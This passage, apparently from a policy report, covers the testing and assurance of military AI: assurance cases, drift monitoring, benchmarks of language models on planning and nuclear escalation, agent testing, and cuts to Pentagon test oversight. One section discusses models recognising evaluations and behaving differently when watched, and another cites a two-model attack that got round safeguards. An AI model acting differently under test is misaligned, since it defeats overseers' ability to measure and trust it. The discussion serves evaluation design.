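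Authors can still fill an assurance case with doubts that they know how to answer. One proposed measure of confidence is the share of doubts, or "defeaters", that have been resolved, such as 19 out of 20. It improves whenever someone adds and resolves an easy one, and the one left open may be the one that matters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a disagreement about whether resolving a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. Much depends on how rigorously doubts are sought and answered. A doubt that a hostile expert with full access to the data raised, and that the authors answered with a new test flight, should count for more than one they thought of themselves and dismissed in a sentence.

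Comparing lists of doubts from two separate teams gives a rough estimate of how many doubts both have missed. If one team lists 20, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's doubts. If it also found about half of all doubts, the total is about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same doubts, so the second team should have a different background from the first.

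### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Habli and colleagues found almost no serious research on whether the effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main earlier review relied on published literature and on what practitioners said about their own work. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, recruited through their own professional networks, and found that the most common ways of checking a case were peer review, defeaters and checklists. The interviewees were wary of numerical confidence scores. These interviews are useful evidence of what practitioners do, but they do not establish that the practitioners' systems are safer.

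The most careful measurement is in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues. Three engineers from a company that specialises in assurance cases and a doctoral student spent about three months on a case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. They worked from public documents and recorded 105 doubts. CERN's experts confirmed all 102 that the team had judged relevant, and decided that two of the three it had dismissed were relevant too. The experts also turned three of the team's claims into doubts and added one new doubt. The team had identified 102 of 108 relevant doubts, or 94 per cent. Ten concerned matters that the public documents did not cover in detail.

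So a skilled team can use a complicated system's paperwork to find real doubts about it. But the experts started from the team's own case, so the 108 doubts exclude any that both groups overlooked. The collider was also a mature system with good documentation, and the researchers expect worse results for less mature ones. Nobody had to make a decision based on the case, and the study did not compare the method with another.

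A more direct experiment seems feasible. Researchers could give several hundred officers the same test results for an imaginary system with a planted flaw, such as a change of model halfway through the test flights. Some officers would receive an ordinary test report, some an assurance case, and some an assurance case with its defeaters. The researchers would count how many in each group approved the system. They would then repeat the exercise with a sound system, to check that the defeaters did not just lead officers to reject any system. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay to assure a real system twice, but the experiment would duplicate only the review.

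### What continues after fielding

Traditional assurance cases are static. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, note that on the traditional view, if engineers have to change the argument once the system is in use, it was invalid from the start. That standard is hard to meet for a learned model in a changing war. Engineers can instead use a dynamic case, which they update with measurements from the system in service.

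The simplest protection is a limit that software enforces while the system runs, such as the one that removes the boxes beyond two kilometres. The operator doesn't have to remember it, and testers can check it directly. But software can enforce a limit only on something it can measure. It can read a rangefinder, but it may be unable to detect that the enemy has started using a new kind of netting. A limit can also remove the aid when a unit most wants it, so commanders will ask for a way to override it, and the case has to cover the override too.

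An army can also introduce a system in stages. Porter and colleagues compare this to training junior doctors. The system first does its least risky task under supervision, while recording what it would have done with the riskier ones. The aid might start by marking recorded video for analysts who have time to check it, and move on to live video once its record is good enough. This requires equipment that records and returns the data, which is much easier to build in at the start.

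At the workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania explained why a statistical guarantee from testing cannot replace monitoring for drift. One method attaches a set of possible labels to each image, such as "tank or lorry", and guarantees that the set contains the right answer 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as those used in testing. It is also an average, so the method could fail every time on a group that makes up less than 5 per cent of cases.

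For the vehicle aid, staff might check 100 of its marks each week against later images. If tests suggest that 80 per cent should be correct, staff could raise an alarm whenever 72 or fewer are correct. If accuracy stayed at 80 per cent, this rule would raise a false alarm about once in 30 weeks. If accuracy fell to 65 per cent, staff would have a 94 per cent chance of noticing in the first week. A fall to 75 per cent would typically take about a month to notice. These figures assume that the marks are independent, so staff should draw them from as many flights as possible.

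An alarm doesn't identify the cause, because precision also falls when enemy vehicles become rarer. Staff need to search some unmarked video as well, since checking marks doesn't reveal missed tanks.

Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system that passed its tests and running some live inputs through it. If the frozen copy does as badly as the fielded aid on the same video, conditions in the field have probably changed, and going back to an earlier version won't help. If the frozen copy does better, a recent update is the likelier cause, and the unit can revert, provided someone has kept the earlier version ready to load and checked that it still works with the drone's current camera.

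The case should specify in advance what will trigger a retest. Kapusta and colleagues call for retests at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unforeseen risk. Not every change needs a full retest. American medical device regulators let manufacturers agree a limited range of modifications beforehand, and Richard and colleagues suggest something similar for military agents. They leave open the harder problem of how large a change in behaviour should force a retest.

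Evidence can also have an expiry date. The aid's summer flights might count as evidence until 1 November or the first snowfall, whichever comes first. Any calendar date is somewhat arbitrary, since a model doesn't suddenly get worse that day, but it obliges someone to look again even if no alarm has gone off. Whoever sets the date should also decide what happens when it arrives. If the aid stays in use until someone objects, a busy headquarters will probably let the date pass. Making the aid stop working until a named officer signs an extension forces that officer to look at the evidence, but it could deprive a unit of a useful tool in the middle of a battle.

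### Adding a new camera

Suppose the army switches to the cheaper, wider-angle camera described earlier. To decide which tests to repeat, testers can go through the case and check which evidence depended on the old camera.

| Existing evidence | What the new camera changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Size, colour and noise of every object | The whole test, on images from the new camera |
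| Simulation | The simulated camera | Validation against new paired flights |
| Integration tests | Data rate, delay, power and heat | Bench tests and full-speed video replay |
| Live flights | Everything the model receives | The whole test, if the first flights go well |
| Operator sessions | Objects look smaller, and the aid may make different errors | A small session first, then the full test if errors or behaviour differ |
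| Limits on range, light and weather | Any limit calculated from the image | All trials of those limits |
| Red-team attacks | Which camouflage works | Old attacks and a search for new ones |
| Radio range and airframe | Perhaps nothing | A check of weight, power and data rate |

Testers should start with the bench tests and stored images because they are cheap. A six-metre vehicle at two kilometres is about 11 pixels long with the new camera, down from 33 with the old one. If the aid can't recognise a vehicle at that size, there is no reason to pay for 120 flights.

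The army could instead shorten the envelope. At about 670 metres the new camera gives the same 33 pixels that the old one gave at two kilometres, so some of the earlier evidence about small objects becomes relevant again. That evidence is still not enough by itself, because the new lens and sensor may alter contrast or colour in ways that affect the model's performance. Flying both cameras on one drone over the same vehicles would reveal any difference with far fewer flights than testing each camera separately.

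If the developer retrains the model for the new camera, drones that keep the old camera need either the old model or a new test of the retrained one.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some doubts will remain when the officer has to decide. Kapusta and colleagues define risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Nobody can estimate the probability for the gap over snow, so it should be recorded as unknown rather than guessed. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, propose a record for each autonomous function that lists its known risks and who is responsible at each stage of its life.

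An entry for the vehicle aid might record that its performance over snow is unknown, that it could miss armour or mark civilian vehicles, and that the software can't detect snow. It would state the temporary rule that operators switch off the boxes over snow. It would also name the officer who accepted the risk and give the date by which testers must fly in winter, because a temporary rule can easily become permanent without a name and a date.

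Kapusta and colleagues do not prescribe who should accept the risk, and the office with that authority differs by country. That office should answer for both the mission and any harm that results, and must be able to refuse the system, restrict its use or pay for more tests. The developer is a poor choice. It is paid on delivery, so it has a reason to find the remaining risk acceptable, and its engineers have spent years becoming convinced that the system works. It also can't judge how badly a platoon needs the aid or what the platoon could use instead, and its staff won't be in the field when the aid misses a tank.

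Developers know the system best, and an officer who accepts a risk without hearing from them may not understand it. Developers should therefore list every weakness they know of and sign that the list is complete. Giving the decision to a commander removes the developer's financial interest, but commanders have their own biases, especially when they are short of equipment and in a hurry, and they still face pressure to say yes. The officer who signs should also have to answer the independent testers' objections in writing.

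## Testing language models and agents used in command

The vehicle aid does one job, and testers can check its answers against what was on the ground. The headquarters that receives the platoon's reports may also use a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It might use the model to summarise two hundred overnight messages or list the risks of a river crossing, jobs that have no single correct answer for testers to check against. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform for such models, with Google's Gemini as the first, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, puts the platform's users at 1.5 million.

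Testers can't list all the conditions in which a language model will operate, because it accepts any text and each user sets a new task by typing it. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts asked testers to give language models special attention. However, the Pentagon's AI testing manual from the same year doesn't cover generative AI.

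An agent is even harder to test, because it pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. Suppose headquarters gives an agent the platoon's report of a tank column. The agent decides which drones and databases to query, asks other agents about fuel and ammunition, and offers the commander three options. Testers have to judge the steps the agent took to produce the options, as well as the options themselves.

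### Planning from a stack of documents

Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage of US planning at which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises. For each one, a model received ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. The experts had also written 1,257 items, most of them points that a brief should contain and the rest mistakes that it should avoid. A separate language model graded the briefs against them. Six of the 20 results were:

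| Model | Items right | Flagged mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 5.0 |

Small differences between models' scores mean little, since all 1,257 items come from only ten crises. Claude Fable 5.1 scored low partly because its provider's content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs. Without those briefs, it did about as well as Claude Opus 5. Testers should still count them, because a headquarters could run into the same filter during a real crisis.

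The models supplied 58 per cent of the required points when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer it. A keyword search of the grader's explanations classified 60 per cent of the failures as outright omissions and under 2 per cent as wrong or unsupported statements, and left 28 per cent unclassified. In one crisis off Cuba, the documents named seven governments that had offered help. Claude Opus 5's brief cited that passage three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners", so an officer reading it would not know which governments to call. To spot such an omission, a commander has to go back to the documents.

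These scores don't show how the models compare with staff officers. No planners wrote briefs, since each would have taken a team a week or more, so nobody knows whether a good staff would score 60 or 95 per cent. The grading is also uncertain. Four planners graded a sample of 190 items and split evenly on 26. On the other 164, the AI grader matched the majority 78 per cent of the time. Overall, it agreed only moderately with the planners, about as well as they agreed with one another. It did worse on the most serious mistakes, which the planners found in 9 per cent of the sampled cases and the grader in 45 per cent. The researchers blame confusing wording, and corrected 13 items before the main test. Even so, the mistake counts in the table are less reliable than the overall scores.

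A brief could also score well on such a test and still recommend something unlawful. *WARBENCH* (2026) argues that tests of military language models mostly score tactical success and neglect legal and ethical limits. MA-Bench partly fills this gap, because its items include the constraints on each operation. The models scored highest on the constraints, at 72 per cent.

### Asking the same question five times

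*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models' advice on nuclear policy changes from run to run. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among holding back, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Software shuffled the order of the options each time.

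A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all matched in only 43 per cent of cases, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24 per cent of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Nuclear options made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these options were threats. They averaged 31 per cent of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

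The 43 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because the models ran at a setting that allows variation and five matching answers is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would produce five identical answers on only about 44 per cent of prompts. Still, a single run is clearly not enough. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on some prompt, five runs will miss this about a third of the time, and testers need 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Consistent answers can also be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

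Multiple choice also forces answers that a model might not otherwise give. The researchers repeated some prompts with "None of the above" added. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation. No human experts answered the scenarios for comparison.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises that unfolded over many turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and either could announce one thing and do another. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Against the other models, Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one, moving from last place to first. These are too few games to rank the models, and the scenarios differed in more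 than their deadlines. Still, the reversal is a good reason to test command advice both with and without time pressure.

### Why one score per answer is not enough

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets 50 steps in a row right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

So about four runs in ten contain at least one error. To complete 50 steps without an error in 95 per cent of runs, the agent would need to be about 99.9 per cent reliable at each step.

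In practice each step builds on what earlier steps produced, so the steps are not independent. If agents complete an average of 99 per cent of steps correctly across full 50-step runs, the share of runs with no error could be anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if no run had more than one error, and 99 per cent if every step failed in 1 per cent of runs, perhaps because a database was down, and the other runs had no errors. Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent fixed four-fifths of its errors, only 0.2 per cent of steps would leave an uncorrected error, and with independent steps about 90 per cent of runs would end without any. But a map reference misread at step three can ruin the next 47 steps even if the agent carries out each of them correctly.

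Testers therefore need to score complete runs. A run of 50 steps counts as one trial, so it would take 299 complete runs without a failure, or nearly 15,000 steps, to support 99 per cent reliability. Testers also need to check the individual steps, because an agent can take a harmful action on the way to a sound recommendation. For example, it might confirm the position of the tank column by having a radar switched on, which would reveal the radar's position to the enemy.

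### Agent Network and the request for a testing tool

The Pentagon announced a large project of this kind, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project, and the contractors include Palantir and Lumbra. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the project as covering campaign planning through execution.

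The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its announcement doesn't specify any tests or pass marks. The department also says that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This limits what the agents can do, but a commander who has seconds to choose among three options is unlikely to think of a fourth that the agents left out, and omission was the most common failure in the planning tests.

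Monitoring every agent's performance is also a major challenge, according to a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme cited in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). Many Pentagon offices are deploying agents, and the official was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own.

Three months before the announcement, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, had asked companies for a common testing tool. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports that the tool should work with any supplier's AI, simulate failing networks, and attack models automatically with hostile prompts. It should also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which testers need to find out whether the AI helps. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon,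 IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) adds that the request covers continuous monitoring and benchmarks that resist "gaming". A shared tool would make suppliers' results easier to compare, but every supplier could also tune its models to the same tests, so testers would have to keep writing new test cases and hold them secret.

### What ordinary tests take for granted

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods can support promises like the one made for Agent Network. They screened 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems and extracted 240 practices, such as methods, metrics and required procedures. They identified what each one assumes about the system being tested. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists in July and August 2026. They found eight assumptions that hold less well for agents, sorted them into four groups, and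 proposed ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

| Group | What tests assume | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the system's behaviour, its inputs and its connections to other systems in advance. | The agent has a limited mission. Testers can recognise a bad sequence of actions behind a good answer. Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen. |
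| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process. Results stay valid until someone declares a change. The objective stays fixed. | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They can find its cause. Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time. |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole. | Testers re-establish confidence in the assembled system. They can observe the messages between agents. They can trace failures to their source. They can detect behaviour that appears only in the group. |
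| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it. | None proposed |

It matters whether testers can specify an agent's possible actions in advance, because they try only a few cases from each class of similar ones. Suppose an agent could move a maintenance unit between support areas or, an hour before the main attack, reassign the unit that screens it. A tester who puts both actions into the class "reassign a unit" and samples one may try only the harmless move. The tester could divide the class more finely, but an agent can combine units, tasks and timings in ways that nobody listed.

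An agent that tracks shipping for a naval task group could lose its stability without anyone changing the software. Officers hand over the watch every few hours, and the agent carries its picture of the surrounding ships from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences with the radar observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The stored material changes what the agent does next, but the version number stays the same, so the usual rules don't require a retest.

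In a failure of composability, three agents might separately plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound by itself, but they assume different positions and timetables for the same units, and the conflict appears only when another agent merges them. Combining models can also weaken their safeguards. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time when attacking either model alone. Although the experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a command system, it gives testers a good reason to attack the whole assembly. DARPA has sought a simulated market in which testers could study how agents adapt, collaborate or deceive.

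The example for supervisability is an officer who approves changes to unit assignments as fast as an agent proposes them. A 99 per cent approval rate could mean that the proposals are excellent or that the officer has stopped reading them. Testers could find out by planting bad proposals, as they do with image operators. Richard and colleagues proposed no claims for this group because it needs research on human operators that their documents did not cover. The gap is serious because the promise that commanders stay in charge of Agent Network depends on effective supervision.

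The study is a careful argument based on documents, and the researchers did not test any agents. Most of the documents come from the United States, Britain and NATO. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and public manuals contain little about the informal methods experienced testers use. The researchers also chose interviewees from their own contacts. So the study is good evidence that published methods do not justify broad claims about agents, but much weaker evidence about what armed forces can do in practice.

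### Methods that could support narrower claims

To grade a whole sequence of actions, testers record every query, message and use of a tool. Software can then check the record against rules, such as a rule that the agent must get permission before sending a drone anywhere. These checks catch harmful steps behind a good answer, however the agent words its text, but they can't show whether the agent asked the right questions. Testers need experts to judge that, who are slow, or a second language model, which needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised a model judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They consider model judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

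Testers can also plant a false report and follow it through the record. If one agent passes it on as "unconfirmed" and the next drops the word, testers can see where the report began to be presented as fact. Other kinds of error may spread differently.

Repeated runs show how much an agent's behaviour varies when testers hold the task, model, tools and starting memory fixed. Unless testers know this variation, they can't tell whether an update made any difference. If an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs before an update and 74 of 100 after it, the six-point drop is about the size of its standard error and could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of that size, testers would need nearly 800 runs of each version. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the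 variation between runs.

These results apply to an agent with the starting memory that testers gave it. After six weeks in a headquarters, the agent's memory will have changed, and the agent may behave differently. Testers can copy its memory from the field and repeat the runs, but the new results will apply only to the memories they copied.

Limiting an agent's mission reduces the range of situations that testers must sample. Makers of self-driving cars state the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is suitable, and test within those limits. An army could likewise approve an agent only to summarise reports about one sector, from six named sources, for a brigade that is defending. Testers can sample that mission reasonably well, but they learn little about what the agent would do if the brigade had to attack. A war is also harder to describe in advance than a road network, partly because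 the enemy tries to create situations that nobody planned for.

Software can enforce limits on an agent, just as it removes the vehicle aid's boxes beyond two kilometres. Software placed between the agent and its tools can block a forbidden action, such as reassigning a unit without an officer's approval, and testers can sometimes prove that it enforces its rules. But the rules have to be precise, and a rule like "do not weaken the main attack" is too vague. Blocking actions also does little about bad advice, because an agent that only presents options can mislead a commander without breaking any rule about its tools. This method therefore helps less with a system like Agent Network than with one that acts by itself.

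An army that fields an agent in stages might first have it prepare options that nobody acts on, while the staff plans as usual and then compares the two sets of plans. This tests the agent on real messages, with gaps in them. It can't show how a commander under pressure would have used the options, or how the enemy would have responded to a plan that nobody carried out. Each new tool also makes new sequences of actions possible, so a good record when the agent could only read databases is weak evidence of how it will perform when it can task drones.

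### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in use. Some current language models show signs of recognising evaluations, and the assumption fails if they behave differently when they do. Training might have made a model answer more cautiously when text looks like a test, without the model having any plan to deceive.

Suppose an agent never breaks a rule when it recognises that it is being tested, but breaks it in 5 per cent of other runs. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test runs, testers will record a failure rate of 1 per cent. More runs of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure, as with a biased simulator. A model's written reasoning may reveal that it has recognised a test, but reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

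Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by removing obvious clues, such as invented countries, unusually tidy documents and tools that always respond at once. They can also replay recorded messages from real operations and compare how the agent behaves with how it behaves in staged scenarios of similar difficulty. If the agent behaves clearly differently, the staged results may not carry over to real use. If there is no difference, the agent may behave the same everywhere, or it may have recognised both as tests. Records of the agent in service are better evidence, but testers get them only after it is fielded.

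Troops train on the same systems that they use in war, so an agent could mistake an exercise for a real crisis, or a real crisis for an exercise. A test of ordinary accuracy would not reveal either error. Testers could run the same scenario with and without signs that it is an exercise and compare the agent's advice. Software that blocks forbidden actions also helps because it applies the same rules whether or not the agent treats the situation as an exercise.

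## Who sets the rules and who can stop a system

A bad test result keeps a system out of service only if someone has the authority to reject the system. An assurance regime is the set of rules, offices and powers that determines what evidence a system needs and who can reject it. Regimes differ in who tests, who pays the tester, who can block fielding, what needs a retest, what the public can read, and whether they cover generative AI, which produces text or images. The United States publishes much more about its arrangements than other large military powers do, so most of the available evidence is American.

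### American law, policy and advice

The strongest American rules are in statute. Congress's auditors, the GAO, note in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that a major weapon programme can't go into full-rate production until it has completed an operational test, and that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the plan for that test. The Director can therefore hold up a programme by rejecting a poor test plan, but can't forbid production. Another official makes that decision after the Director has reported to the Secretary and to Congress, though a bad report can make the weapon awkward to buy.

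A programme counts as "major" mainly because of its cost. The vehicle aid would cost far too little to qualify unless the army bought it as part of a larger programme. The Director's office oversees smaller programmes only if it puts them on its oversight list.

Each service's own test agency runs the operational tests. The programme normally pays for them, so a manager who is short of money has a reason to want a short test. The Director's office has a separate budget, and its staff judge whether the test was adequate.

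The Pentagon's own policies rank below the statute. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI, which contains the rule on four datasets, took effect in December 2024. It applies to every purchasing route and to secret programmes, and it requires testing to keep pace with model updates and to continue once the system is in service. Testers must also consider the Pentagon's five ethical principles, that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Director approves any exceptions, but only for systems on the oversight list, so a programme that leaves the list is no longer subject to this check.

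The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and "other advanced types" until methods for testing them mature. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, usually in simulation, and the AI pilots that flew the X-62A learned largely this way. So the Pentagon's most detailed rules for operational testing of AI don't cover those pilots, or the language models that staff now use at headquarters. Such systems still come under the statute and the general test instruction where these apply. But their testers have to work out what an adequate test is, and they have no rule to cite against a programme manager who wants a smaller one.

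The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It would apply to the vehicle aid only if the army connected the aid to a weapon, such as a drone that attacks whatever the model marks. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would then have to review the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research would join them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. The directive also calls for realistic tests, and for further tests after software changes to confirm that safety features still work.

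The Pentagon's two developmental testing guidebooks of 2025, one on AI and one on autonomous systems, are only advice. GAO points out that test guidance is generally not binding, so a programme manager may ignore what the guidebooks recommend about simulators or red teams.

| Rule | What it requires | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | An operational test of major programmes before full-rate production | Congress |
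| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review of autonomous weapons, and realistic tests | For the review, the deputy secretary, in urgent military need |
| AI testing manual | Independent data, tests with operators, testing in service | The Director, for systems on the oversight list |
| Developmental guidebooks | Nothing binding | The programme manager |

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January created a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Secretary Pete Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board cannot waive the statute, but the manual and the directive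 are department policy, so it could apparently waive much of what they require, including the independent test data. Having this power doesn't mean the board has waived any test.

Companies that supply AI models also provide a check from outside the government, because their terms often forbid certain uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, says the strategy calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A supplier that accepted this would lose most of its power to stop a use it thought unsafe. People may disagree about whether a supplier should have that power. It knows its model's weaknesses, but voters can't remove its managers, and commanders need to know that a tool will remain available.

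### The cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director's office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* adds that the new structure had 15 military staff and one senior leader, and that contractor support ended.

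A year later GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) described the results. The office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, though very unevenly:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

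The figures for May add up to 89, so the table evidently leaves out some of the 126 posts. Cyber has almost as many posts as before. Land warfare, which would presumably cover an aid for a reconnaissance platoon, has about a quarter of the posts it had. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation also abolished two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Its name suggests that it was the part of the office closest to AI.

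The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173 in fiscal year 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. Some of the 92 programmes would have left the list anyway because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. In other cases the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee them, and the published reasons don't show how often a staff shortage led to that decision. The list shrank less than the staff did, so the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the cuts to about 3.8 after the partial recovery. These ratios are crude, since not everyone in the office oversees programmes, but they are consistent with what the remaining staff told the auditors. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, said that they had more programmes than before, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. Electronic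 warfare was one of the fields in which the office lacked expertise.

Other losses were less visible. The Institute for Defense Analyses, the contractor that manages the office's test data, had to stop work, and the action officers lost access to the data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for work on secret programmes. The office lost its civilian deputy directors, whose rank was roughly equivalent to a two-star general's. A lower-ranking tester will find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate, regardless of any legal protections for independence.

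The gap is widest in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. Action officers worried that the services could choose the fast route to avoid operational tests. GAO made no recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should require some form of oversight for these programmes. AI developers who update their software every few weeks have good reasons to prefer a fast route.

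Congress has pushed back through the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In the letter, Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote that the department was not meeting this requirement. Military Times reports that the Director's office also missed a 60-day deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

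The public can now see less of what the office finds. Its annual reports had been online for years but are now behind a log-in that requires a Pentagon access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the department feared that adversaries would use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Software can now piece together scattered facts much faster than an analyst could, so the fear is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to hide old reports that were unclassified and that many people had already copied. The watchdog group POGO found the files still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August, without links, and republished them. The argument is stronger for future reports, but the law still requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version.

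GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it didn't report a case in which this had happened. Its evidence on the risk comes largely from interviews with action officers, who know the work best but have lost colleagues and have an interest in a larger office. The absence of a known case is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because a year is a short time in weapons procurement and undocumented faults don't appear in records. GAO also found that the cuts had streamlined some processes.

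### The office that is supposed to check AI earlier

Operational tests come late, when faults are expensive to fix. The Pentagon's chief AI office is supposed to influence systems earlier, through a programme called Responsible AI, which turns the five ethical principles into tools and procedures. The office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out.

GAO's October report found that the programme was understaffed, with only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February 2026 (also reported by Oliverio, 2026, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The ten posts included one for an AI ethicist. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the programme's 2022 plan were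 unfinished in April 2026.

A working council is meant to let the services and agencies share solutions. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Air Force officials told GAO's auditors they had struggled to learn what others were doing while building their own oversight system. The council now meets again, but it has no charter that sets its roles or how often it meets, so GAO thinks it could lapse again. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter and to deal with the staffing.

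The auditors also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each, in the summer of 2025. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Practice on the individual systems was patchier:

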